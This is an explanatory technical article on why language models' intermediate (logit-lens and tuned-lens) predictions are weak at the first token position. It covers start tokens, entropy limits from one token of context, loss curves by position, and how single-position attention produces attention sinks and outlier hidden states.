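# Why language models' intermediate predictions are weak and unreliable at the first token

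## What is read from a language model at its first position?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position. It computes these distributions through a stack of layers. Since 2020, researchers have also decoded provisional distributions from the intermediate layers, hoping to see how a prediction forms. At the first position, the final prediction is often weak, and the provisional ones may change from layer to layer or make no sense. To explain why, we first have to specify what we are reading, because the phrase "the first token" is imprecise.

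### Tokens, positions and the causal mask

Researchers call the fragments *tokens*. In most current models they are subwords. A common word such as "is" usually has its own token, while a rarer word is split into pieces like "cious" or "ing". The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this work began. Developers add a few special tokens to the list. The most important one here is the *start token*, often written BOS, for "beginning of sequence". Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, place one before every text, but not every model's input begins with one.

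A language model assigns a probability to a whole text of $T$ tokens by multiplying one factor per token:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}).$$

$P(x_1)$ is the only factor that doesn't condition on earlier text. A transformer needs some input before the text to compute it, and a start token can provide that input.

A transformer computes all the factors in a single pass. Each token enters at its own *position* as a vector called its embedding, and many models add a second vector that encodes the position. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it computes a query vector from that position, and a key vector and a value vector from every position it can attend to. It takes the inner product of the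 query with each key, turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. The MLP applies the same transformation to each position separately, so a token can affect the output at another position only through attention.

The *causal mask* sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. The output at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. It can serve as a prediction of token $t+1$ because token $t+1$ does not affect it. At position 1, the output depends only on the first token.

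### From hidden state to distribution

Between layers the model holds one vector per position, the *hidden state*. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, it consists of 1,600 numbers. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds an update to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the hidden state at any position is a running sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell ,$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_k$ is whatever the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the same sum under its usual name, the residual stream.

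After the last layer, $L$, two more steps produce the prediction. The first, *normalisation*, brings the hidden state to a standard size. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. A common variant, RMSnorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Either way, multiplying the hidden state by ten leaves the result practically unchanged. The division preserves the coordinates' relative sizes, so if one coordinate is far larger than the rest, the others end up close to zero.

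The *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary item, then turns the normalised vector into one score, or *logit*, per item. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L),\qquad p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

Two quantities help to describe such a distribution. *Entropy*, $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, measures how spread out it is. It is zero if one token takes all the probability, and about 15.6 bits if all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution, $Q$, is from another, $P$:

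$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero only when they agree. In work on intermediate layers, $P$ is usually the model's final distribution and $Q$ the provisional one, and swapping them changes the value. Suppose the final distribution gives two tokens 80 and 20 per cent, and the provisional one gives them 50 each. The divergence is then 0.28 bits in the usual order and 0.32 bits in the reverse. A provisional distribution can be very confident, with entropy near zero, and still have a large KL divergence from the final one.

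### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. If normalisation and unembedding turn the last hidden state into a prediction, one can apply the same two steps to an earlier hidden state and look at what comes out:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The softmax of these logits is the *intermediate guess* at layer $\ell$. Since $h_L$ equals $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, the formula amounts to setting those updates to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) presents it this way. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their version of the formula to simplify the notation. Omitting it in practice would be risky wherever hidden states have unusual lengths, because a longer vector would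 yield larger logits and a guess that looks more confident than it should.

The method is not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would lose no information but produce gibberish under the lens. The 2020 post suggests two reasons why this mostly does not happen in GPT-2. First, layers add to the hidden state, so keeping the same coordinate system is easier than changing it. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. GPT-2's intermediate guesses tend to progress from nonsense in the earliest layers to shallow guesses of roughly the right kind of word, and then to better guesses, although some of these phases can be missing.

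The logit lens does badly on several other model families, and Belrose and colleagues designed the *tuned lens* as a repair. They put a learned affine map, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, in front of it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's output. The map starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Each layer has its own map, which is shared across all positions. Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's final distribution rather than the true next token, to discourage it from learning things about text that the model has not learned. A perfect tuned lens would therefore reproduce the model's final prediction even where that prediction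 is poor.

Neither lens shows how the model arrives at its output. Barez and colleagues stress that a token can be decoded from the hidden state even if the later layers don't use that information.

### How to read a grid of guesses

Applying a lens at every layer and position gives a number for each vocabulary token in each of those places. These are too many to look at, so the usual plot has one cell per layer and position and shows only the top guess there. In the plots of *interpreting GPT*, the input tokens run along the bottom, the correct next tokens run along the top, and the layers run up the vertical axis. Each cell's colour shows the logit of its top guess. An outline marks each cell whose top guess matches the final one, and an asterisk marks each column where the model's guess was correct.

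A column is read from the bottom up, from earlier layers to later ones. In an example from Northeastern's university course page *Week 1*, the successive readings at the last position of "Miles Davis plays the" are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The *prediction depth* is the number of layers after which the top guess no longer changes. In this example, the guess is still changing at the final reading. Wrong guesses in earlier layers can be informative. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's earlier layers predict "oreceptor" and its later layers predict "oregressive".

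The top guess is only one part of each layer's distribution, so the post also plots the rank each layer gives to the token that the final layer ranks first, and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. Based on the KL plots, nostalgebraist described the distribution as jumping away from the input after the first layer and then moving smoothly to the output. A commenter objected that KL divergence is not a true distance and cannot measure progress along a path, and nostalgebraist conceded in an addendum that the description was misleading.

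### Which token does the first position predict?

Each column shows predictions for the token after the one printed beneath it, so it is easy to be off by one when reading them. For example, if each word in "Miles Davis plays the" is one token, the column above "Miles" shows predictions for the token after it, which is "Davis" in this text.

| Position | Input without a start token | Its output predicts | Input with a start token | Its output predicts |
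|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miles | Davis | start token | Miles |
| 2 | Davis | plays | Miles | Davis |
| 3 | plays | the | Davis | plays |
| 4 | the | the fifth word ("trumpet") | plays | the |
| 5 | – | – | the | the fifth word ("trumpet") |

Without a start token, the output at position 1 predicts token 2, and no output predicts token 1. Adding a start token means the model also has to predict the first word, "Miles", and moves every word one position later. "First position" always means position 1, whichever token is there, so the first word of the text may be at position 2. Positions are numbered from 1 here, as in Phuong and Hutter. Most code and many papers number them from 0, so their "position zero" is position 1 in this table.

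### Three different things can stand there

In the simplest case, the first position holds a start token. This token is the same in every sequence, and the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens, so the hidden states at that position are the same for every text the model processes. A lens applied to them therefore gives the same readings for every text, and testing more texts adds no new observations.

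If a model has no start token, its first position may hold the actual first word of a document. In that case, the readings depend on that word and on what the model has learned about how documents begin.

Position 1 may also hold a word from the middle of a document. Phuong and Hutter describe how developers crudely break articles that exceed the model's maximum length into shorter chunks. To train their lenses, Belrose and colleagues joined documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Most chunks made this way start partway through a text. For example, a chunk might start with "plays" because "Miles Davis" was at the end of the previous chunk. To the model, "plays" then looks like the start of a text.

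Common software can make these cases hard to tell apart. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, prepends a start token by default, even for models trained without one, so a researcher can be reading a start token without having typed one. The code comments in its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* explain that it does this because attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) tend to use the first position as a resting state. The library also has a helper for preparing training text, described in *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*. The helper does not truncate texts one by one, and by default it adds a start token to every row of output, so the start token can precede the middle of a sentence. The documentation says that preparing text this way avoids a bias in the early tokens of models with a learned vector for each position,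 such as the bias from news articles that all begin with "CNN".

An experiment in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gives direct evidence that the start token and the first position have separate effects. It examined *attention sinks*, positions that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. In three models whose tokenizers supply a start token, the experimenters swapped that token with the one at position 16. They couldn't do this in two other models in the study, whose tokenizers supply no start token. After the swap, sinks appeared both at position 16, which now held the start token, and at position 1, which now held an ordinary token, although the strength of the sink at position 1 varied between models. A result reported "at the first token" without identifying the token therefore mixes two effects that researchers can separate.

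The best-known plots of the logit lens do not show the first position. The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a segment from the middle of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, shown in two plots of ten tokens each. The model received all the earlier text, but the plots omit it, so the leftmost column is far from position 1. *Comparing prediction trajectories*, the tutorial for the tuned lens software, feeds a small model 28 tokens of Tolkien's ring verse, with no start token, and plots only the third line. The word "One" occurs at positions 1, 9 and 16 of that input. The plot includes position 16, which follows two complete lines in which "Ring" came after "One", but not position 1, which has no text before it.

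Three causes could explain the poor readings at the first position. First, one token may provide so little information about the next that even an ideal model would have to spread its probability widely. Second, attention at position 1 has no other token to draw on, so the layers can only rework the vector they started with. Third, in many models the hidden state there becomes an outlier with a very large norm. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that Nicola Cancedda saw this large norm as the cause of the heavy attention that the first token receives from the rest of the sequence.

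## How much can one token tell about the next?

The simplest of the three causes is that one token may carry little information about the next. We can assess this with only the model's final output and some statistics of text. The same limit applies to intermediate layers' predictions, since no layer can extract information that the input doesn't contain.

### Entropy with no context, one token and more

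Suppose we pick a random place in a large collection of text and try to predict the token there without looking at anything before it. The best we can do is use the overall frequency of each token, $p(v)$. The uncertainty that remains is the *unigram entropy*:

$$H_0=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

If we also know the previous token, $u$, we can use the frequencies of the tokens that follow $u$, written $p(v\mid u)$. Some tokens narrow down their successor more than others, so we average the remaining uncertainty over all $u$, weighting each by how often it occurs. This gives the *bigram conditional entropy*:

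$$H_1=-\sum_u p(u)\sum_v p(v\mid u)\log p(v\mid u).$$

The *entropy given $n$ earlier tokens*, $H_n$, is the same average over all sequences of $n$ tokens. When a text has no start token, the output at position 1 predicts token 2 from token 1 alone, so the relevant entropy is $H_1$.

Research on model performance mostly uses natural logarithms, which give entropies in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the maximum entropy for GPT-2's vocabulary, 15.6 bits, is 10.8 nats. The unigram entropy of real text is lower, because some tokens are far more common than others.

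On average, extra context cannot increase the uncertainty of the best possible prediction. A predictor that receives one more earlier token could always ignore it and do as well as before, so $H_0\ge H_1\ge H_2$ and so on. We can also write out the size of the first step:

$$H_0-H_1=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens. It is the KL divergence of the actual frequencies of token pairs from the frequencies they would have if neighbours were independent. KL divergence is never negative, so $H_1$ can't exceed $H_0$, and they are equal only if a token carries no information about the next.

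A trained model may do worse than the best possible prediction. Its *loss* on a token is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss has two parts, as Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. With $n$ tokens of context, it is

$$\text{average loss}=H_n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{text}\,\|\,\text{model}).$$

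The entropy is a property of the text and no model can get below it, so only the divergence measures the model's shortfall. A broad distribution at the first position is therefore not a fault in itself. If a thousand continuations are plausible, a model that put 90 per cent on one of them would have a higher loss than a model that spread its probability among them.

All of this concerns averages, and an extra token can make an individual prediction worse even for an ideal predictor. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using transformers trained on sequences of coin flips, with each sequence produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. If the bag holds three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time, heads and tails are equally likely on the first flip, and the expected loss is 1 bit.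 After one head, the best predictor raises the probability of another head to 58 per cent. The expected loss on the second flip then falls to 0.98 bits on average over the three coins, but rises to 1.02 bits if the coin is the fair one.

### How loss falls with position

The best-known measurements of loss at separate positions are in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of up to about 1.5 billion parameters on web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. For a fixed model size, loss fell roughly as a power law in position, meaning that each doubling of the position cut it by about the same fraction. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, where loss did not fall steadily with model size. The models were tiny by current standards, but much of the later work builds on these results.

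Kaplan and colleagues considered two explanations for the power law. It might come from correlations in language that also decline as a power law, or it might be a general feature of the architecture and its training. Henighan and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation when they trained the same kind of transformer on other data, because the shape of the loss curve depended on the data. Loss on video, measured frame by frame, also followed a power law plus a constant, but loss on images was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture.

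For language, Henighan and colleagues offer a rough formula for the loss on token $t$:

$$L(t)\approx L(N)+\frac{L_U-L(N)}{t^{\,p}},\qquad t\ge 1,\quad p<1.$$

Here $L_U$ is the unigram entropy, $L(N)$ is the loss that a model with $N$ parameters approaches far into the text, and the power $p$ is roughly the same for all model sizes. The paper describes the formula as imperfect and uses it to estimate how much information one stretch of text carries about the next.

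The table shows what this implies for the illustrative values $L_U=7$, $L(N)=2.5$ and $p=0.5$. Its last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

| $t$ | Earlier tokens | $L(t)$ in nats | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.00 | 1,097 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.68 | 294 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.75 | 116 |
| 100 | 99 | 2.95 | 19 |

In the formula, $t$ must be the number of the token that the model is predicting, because at $t=1$ the formula gives exactly $L_U$, the uncertainty without any context. The first position's output predicts token 2, so it belongs in the row for $t=2$. With these values, one token of context removes 1.32 of the 4.5 nats that a long context would remove, or 29 per cent. The model cannot remove the remaining 71 per cent at the first position, however well it works.

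The formula also implies that model size matters less near the start. If a larger model lowers $L(N)$ from 2.5 to 2.0, the loss falls by 0.45 nats at $t=100$, by 0.25 at $t=4$, by 0.15 at $t=2$, and not at all at $t=1$. Size doesn't help at $t=1$ because predicting a token without context requires only a list of token frequencies, which even a very small model can store.

Kaplan and colleagues do not specify in their appendix whether their "first token" has any context. They probably count tokens as in the later formula, since the two teams overlap. In that case, the output at position 1 corresponds to their second token, where larger models did improve, and their finding about the first token would apply only to a prediction made before any text, such as the output at a start token.

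### Short-context models do better on early tokens

In the same appendix, Kaplan and colleagues also report results for models trained on sequences of only 8 tokens. On very early tokens, even modestly sized ones had lower loss than the largest models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, a difference that the information limit cannot explain.

If both kinds of model are given the same text at those positions, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference in loss must come from the divergence term. The large models had therefore not reached the lowest possible loss, since smaller ones predicted better from the same few tokens.

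Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to capacity, since a model that never receives more than 8 tokens can devote all its parameters to short contexts. The training objective also favors short-context models at early positions. It averages the loss over all positions, so each position counts for 1/8 in an 8-token sequence and 1/1,024 in a 1,024-token one. A long-context model therefore gains 128 times less from the same improvement to its first prediction. The experiment does not separate these two explanations or rule out that something else about long-context models harms their early predictions.

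The comparison is fair only if the short and long sequences begin at similar places in documents, which the appendix doesn't confirm. If one set had more document openings, its early tokens could be easier or harder to predict, regardless of the model.

### Why one token is not enough

In some kinds of sequence, one token of context predicts the next token as well as a thousand would. Riechers and colleagues include a process that produces zeros and ones but never two ones in a row. The previous symbol contains everything relevant to the next one, so a well-trained transformer's loss reaches its final level after a single observation. When the data are independent flips of a coin with known bias, context doesn't help, and the loss is flat from the start. The first position is at a disadvantage only when the data has dependencies longer than one token.

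Riechers and colleagues identify two features of language that can each produce a power-law decline. First, a text collection mixes many sources, and the start of a sequence is not enough to determine its language, genre or author. The bag of coins is a minimal model of this. With very many coins, the average excess uncertainty after many flips is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, where $\ell$ is the number of flips so far, so doubling the context halves the excess. Second, grammar nests phrases inside other phrases, which creates dependencies at many distances. These dependencies are enough to produce a power law even if all the text comes from one source.

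These derivations explain the general shape of the curve, but the rate of decline in real text has to be measured. With one token of context, we could in principle count pairs, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion of them. With two tokens, there are 127 trillion possible triples, so counting soon becomes impractical. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on growing portions of two datasets, TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). A model's loss with $n$ tokens of context is an upper bound on $H_n$, and the bound becomes tighter as the training set grows.

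They assume that the entropy approaches its long-context limit $H_\infty$ as a power law,

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma},$$

and estimate $\gamma$ from the initial decline of the loss in the models trained on the most data. The result is 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Both exponents imply a slow decline. If the power law holds, halving the excess uncertainty that remains after one token takes about 8 tokens of context in TinyStories and about 14 in WikiText.

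This work also gives reason to think that, at least in these models, the information limit accounts for most of the weakness of predictions at the first position. At small $n$, the losses converged to a limiting curve as the training set grew, and the curves agreed across several types of model, including Mamba, which has no attention, and infini-gram, which predicts from counts of token sequences. A defect specific to transformers would be unlikely to appear in all of them. This doesn't contradict the 8-token result, since the data and context lengths were different, but it suggests that the shortfall is not large everywhere. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that their tests cover useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so the exponents may not hold for the contexts and datasets of current commercial models.

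Models also learn to use short contexts first. A model can use a token $n$ places back only if the training set is large enough for correlations at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that the data needed grows as $n^{1.76}$ for TinyStories, so predictions from a single token are among the earliest to stop improving. Kaplan and colleagues also observed that models learn short-range information before longer-range correlations during training.

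### Following one prediction as its context grows

A curve of loss by position compares predictions of different tokens. To isolate the effect of context, one can hold the target fixed and vary how much of the preceding text the model receives. Cífka and Liutkus (2022) call this *context length probing* in their paper *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*. For each target, they take the model's prediction from the last token alone, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023. They use the longest context as the reference and compute

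$$\mathcal D_c=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{longest context}}\,\|\,P_{\text{last }c\text{ tokens}}\big).$$

They prefer this measure to the loss because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that followed, while many other continuations may be plausible. A drop in $\mathcal D_c$ when one more token enters the context indicates that the token added information the nearer ones lacked. Some tokens instead raise $\mathcal D_c$, moving the prediction away from the reference.

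One of their examples is a passage in which an owl swoops into a dining room and a guest is "mortally afraid of birds". With only the last token, the model has to predict "birds" from "of". When the context reaches back to the guest running from the house but not to the owl, the top guesses are "the", "them", "him", "Harry" and "spiders". The words "owl" and "swoop", further back, are among the tokens that bring the prediction closest to its final form. Nearby words supply the grammar of the phrase, but the reason to expect "birds" comes from earlier in the passage.

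Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two versions of GPT-2 and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on eight English documents with about 20,700 tokens. Gains in performance came mostly from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. In GPT-J, the loss for most parts of speech levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest category to predict from short contexts but became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving, presumably because names recur within a document. Cífka and Liutkus acknowledge that the sample is small, but the difference between categories suggests that how much a short context hurts prediction depends on the token to be predicted.

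The prediction from one token of context is the model's output at the first position of a sequence that starts with that token. Its divergence from the full-context prediction therefore reflects both the missing context and any trouble the model has with the first position, and the method can't separate the two.

### Document openings and mid-document chunks

Loss at the first few positions also depends on where the sequences begin. If every sequence starts at the beginning of a document, the first tokens come from a special distribution of titles, datelines and standard phrases. With the "CNN" articles from the TransformerLens documentation, a model could predict the first word almost perfectly without any context, and the loss might then rise as the articles diverge. This doesn't conflict with the inequality for $H_n$, which holds the target's distribution fixed and adds context. To conclude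 that uncertainty can't rise from one position to the next, we must also assume, as Riechers and colleagues do explicitly, that the process is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position.

Chunks cut at arbitrary points come closer to satisfying that assumption, though they may begin with the second half of a word. The model has fewer conventions to rely on in such a chunk than in the opening of a text. The same model can therefore give different curves for the two kinds of sequence without either curve being wrong.

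How well a model handles a truncated context depends on its training. A model trained on chunks that start at arbitrary points in a text has learned to predict from such points, so Cífka and Liutkus consider it legitimate to give it a truncated context. A model trained only on complete documents might first need further training on randomly shifted text.

Some datasets remove the confound in advance. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He et al., 2025) uses LongCrawl64, whose creators "rolled" each sequence by shifting it a random amount and moving the tokens that fell off one end to the other. After rolling, predicting a token from the 90 before it is about equally hard anywhere in the sequence. If the loss is lower at position 100 than at position 90, the ten extra tokens of context must have helped. Without rolling, the loss might be lower only because the tokens at position 100 are easier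 to predict.

Lin and colleagues also warn against drawing such conclusions from perplexity over a whole context, which is the exponential of the average loss up to a given length. Suppose the loss is 5.68 nats at position 1 and exactly 3 nats at every later position. The average is 3.27 nats over the first 10 positions and 3.03 over the first 100. Perplexity keeps falling even though additional context stops helping after position 2, because the high first loss is averaged over more positions. Smoothing can also hide the first position entirely. Lin and colleagues plot a moving average over 101 tokens, which suits their interest in long contexts but leaves no separate value for position 1.

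### Some first tokens almost determine the second

Even a clean curve for loss by position averages over very different first tokens. If "Kong" follows "Hong" 95 per cent of the time and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 5 per cent equally, the entropy after "Hong" is 0.54 nats. If "the" has 1,000 equally likely successors, the entropy after it is 6.9 nats. In a sample where 1 first token in 100 is like "Hong" and the rest are like "the", the average entropy is 6.8 nats, which almost completely hides the predictable cases.

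These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how to read a model's output at position 1. A good model should make a sharp prediction after "Hong" and a vague one after "the", and the opposite in either case would indicate a problem. How uncertain the output should be therefore depends on the first token as well as on the position.

Some tokens fall between these extremes. They leave only a few candidates for the next token but don't help to choose among them. Riechers and colleagues built a toy dataset in which half the sequences mention Mr. Dursley and the other half Mr. Wonka. The first time "Mr." appears, the best a model can do is give each name a probability of 50 per cent. Later occurrences are easy to complete, but only for a model that can look back at the earlier name, and there is no earlier name when "Mr." is the first token.

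## How does a transformer process a token that can attend only to itself?

Even an ideal predictor can infer little about the next token from a single token, and a transformer also processes the first token differently from all later ones. Because the first token can attend only to itself, the attention part of each layer performs a much simpler calculation there than at any other position.

### Attention over a single position

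In one attention head, let $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ be the query, key and value at position $t$, and let $d$ be the number of coordinates in a query. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output, are

$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}a_{tj}\,v_j .$$

At position 1 the sum in the denominator has a single term, which equals the numerator. So

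$$a_{11}=1,\qquad o_1=v_1 .$$

Every head returns the token's own value vector, whatever its query and key are. For contrast with position 2, suppose a head's value vectors are (3, 0) for the first token and (0, 3) for the second.

| Position | Scores | Weights | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | (3.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | (2.19, 0.81) | 2.34 |
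| 2 | 3 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | (2.86, 0.14) | 2.86 |

Raising the attention score from 1 to 100 has no effect at position 1, where the token can attend only to itself. At position 2, the scores determine how the two value vectors are mixed. The mixture is shorter than either vector because they point in different directions.

### One token determines the whole column

A head computes its value vector by multiplying the normalised hidden state by a matrix $W_V$, and a second matrix, $W_O$, maps the head's output back to the size of the hidden state. At position 1 no weights intervene, so we can merge the two matrices and add up the heads:

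$$\text{attention update}=M_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad M_\ell=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O W_V .$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ is the same for every text, so at the first position the layer reduces to a normalisation, a fixed matrix and an MLP. (GPT-2 also adds constant offsets, which don't affect the argument.) *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* points out that we can treat the first position's hidden states as the output of an MLP applied to the token's embedding.

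For a fixed model and position encoding, the embedding at position 1 depends only on the token. Each layer uses only the previous layer's result at that position, so every hidden state there also depends only on the token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are at most 50,257 different columns of intermediate predictions at position 1, and one could compute them all in advance. All documents that begin with the token "The" have the same first column.

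The model's task at this position is equally limited. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model with a start token has to learn the fixed distribution of the first real token. Without a start token, it has to learn a table of bigram distributions, one for each possible first token.

Whether the first token's position affects its hidden states depends on the type of position encoding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The vector for position 1 is the same in every text, but it affects the first token's value vectors and everything computed from them. Most current open models, including the Llama family, use *rotary* encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This rotation changes only the attention scores, and the first token's only score has no effect on its output.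 Changing the first token's angle can therefore alter how later tokens attend to it, but not its own hidden states.

### Heads with nothing to fetch

Some heads retrieve earlier text. An *induction head*, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Miles Davis" appears early in a text, such a head can raise the score of "Davis" when "Miles" comes up again. When "Miles" is the first token, there is no earlier occurrence. The head can't return zero, because its attention weights must sum to 1, so it returns the value vector of "Miles" and the layer adds the result to the hidden state. If the head normally raises the score of whatever token it attends to, it will raise the score of "Miles", which is a poor guess for the next word.

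A head at a later position can avoid this problem by putting most of its weight on an attention sink whose value vector is short. The first position can attend only to itself, but it is usually the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens in five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 1B. Where the first token's value vector is short, heads add relatively little at position 1 even when they have nothing useful to contribute. In the first layer of Llama models, however, the attention output is longest at position 1, which may help later parts of the network identify that position.

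### How averaging reveals the first position

A rotary model's token embeddings don't indicate which token is first. The embedding of "plays" is the same at position 1 as at position 50, so the information has to come from the causal mask. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without a mask or any position encoding, rearranging the other tokens would leave a position's output unchanged. The mask breaks this symmetry because each position then averages over a different number of tokens.

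This difference exists even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) analyses a randomly initialised model with 12 heads and hidden states of 768 numbers. The model's attention scores have a variance of only about 0.008, so the weights are almost equal. If $t$ independent value vectors each receive weight $1/t$, the variance of their average is $1/t$ of the variance of one vector. The variance therefore drops most steeply between positions 1 and 2, where it halves.

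Value vectors in a trained model are not independent. Peng and colleagues model this by giving every value vector a length of 1 and a component $\alpha$ along a direction shared by all tokens. The remainder points in a random direction specific to the token. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

$$\mathbb E\,\|o_t\|^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_j a_{tj}^2\Big].$$

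At position 1 the sum of squared weights is 1, its maximum. If $\alpha=0.6$, the typical length is 1 at position 1, 0.82 for an equal mixture of two tokens and 0.61 for an equal mixture of a hundred. Measurements in the first layer follow the same trend. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the length falls from 0.87 at position 1 to 0.82 at position 2 and 0.59 at position 65. In Llama 3.2 1B the first two values are 1.04 and 1.03, so length alone would barely distinguish those positions.

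Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether a token becomes an attention sink when it can attend only to itself. In Llama 2 7B, they masked attention so that the token at position 11 could attend only to itself, and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. The token became an attention sink, and the same intervention worked in Llama 3 8B. A token therefore does not have to be first in the sequence to become a sink.

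In a second experiment, Li and colleagues left the mask alone and changed the attention output at position 11. They computed the mean value vector, $\mu$, over random tokens and moved the output away from it by a factor $\lambda$:

$$o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu).$$

This also produced a sink, and a larger $\lambda$ produced a stronger one. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ lengthened the vector but did not produce a sink.

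That control seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' view that the MLPs detect the longer output, but their model could reconcile the findings. With $\alpha=0.6$, averaging over a hundred tokens leaves the shared component at 0.6 but shrinks the token-specific one from 0.8 to 0.08. Scaling the whole vector preserves the ratio between the two components, while moving the vector away from the mean increases the token-specific share. The MLPs may be responding to that share rather than to length.

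Peng and colleagues also suggest that an unmixed output keeps a more consistent direction from one text to another. This is harder to accept because, in their model, averaging removes what is specific to each token, so averages would resemble each other more than unmixed outputs do. Li and colleagues measured sequences of random tokens and found that variation between inputs was greatest at position 1. The consistency that Peng and colleagues observed appears after the MLPs have acted.

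### From a faint mark to a fixed state

Peng and colleagues call the mechanism that turns this early difference into a sink the *P0-Sink Circuit*, where P0 stands for "position zero". They ran 1,024 sequences of up to 64 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B without a start token. When they subtracted the output of one first-layer head, the hidden states at the first position already formed a cluster inside the first layer's MLP. After two layers, the hidden states at that position pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the first token was. They had also become very long, which the next section explains.

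*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) had already described a more specific version of this mechanism in Llama 2 7B. In the model's first layer, a token's query and key are almost orthogonal, so heads give more weight to other tokens than to the token itself. The first token can attend only to itself, which produces an unusual attention output. A single neuron in the first MLP perfectly separated first tokens from later ones.

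Two neurons in the second layer's MLP, 7890 and 10411, then write large values into the hidden state. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these "sink neurons" to zero, the unusually long hidden states became much shorter. Li and colleagues also identified neuron 7890 in the same model and found that it responded strongly to the first token but hardly at all to later ones.

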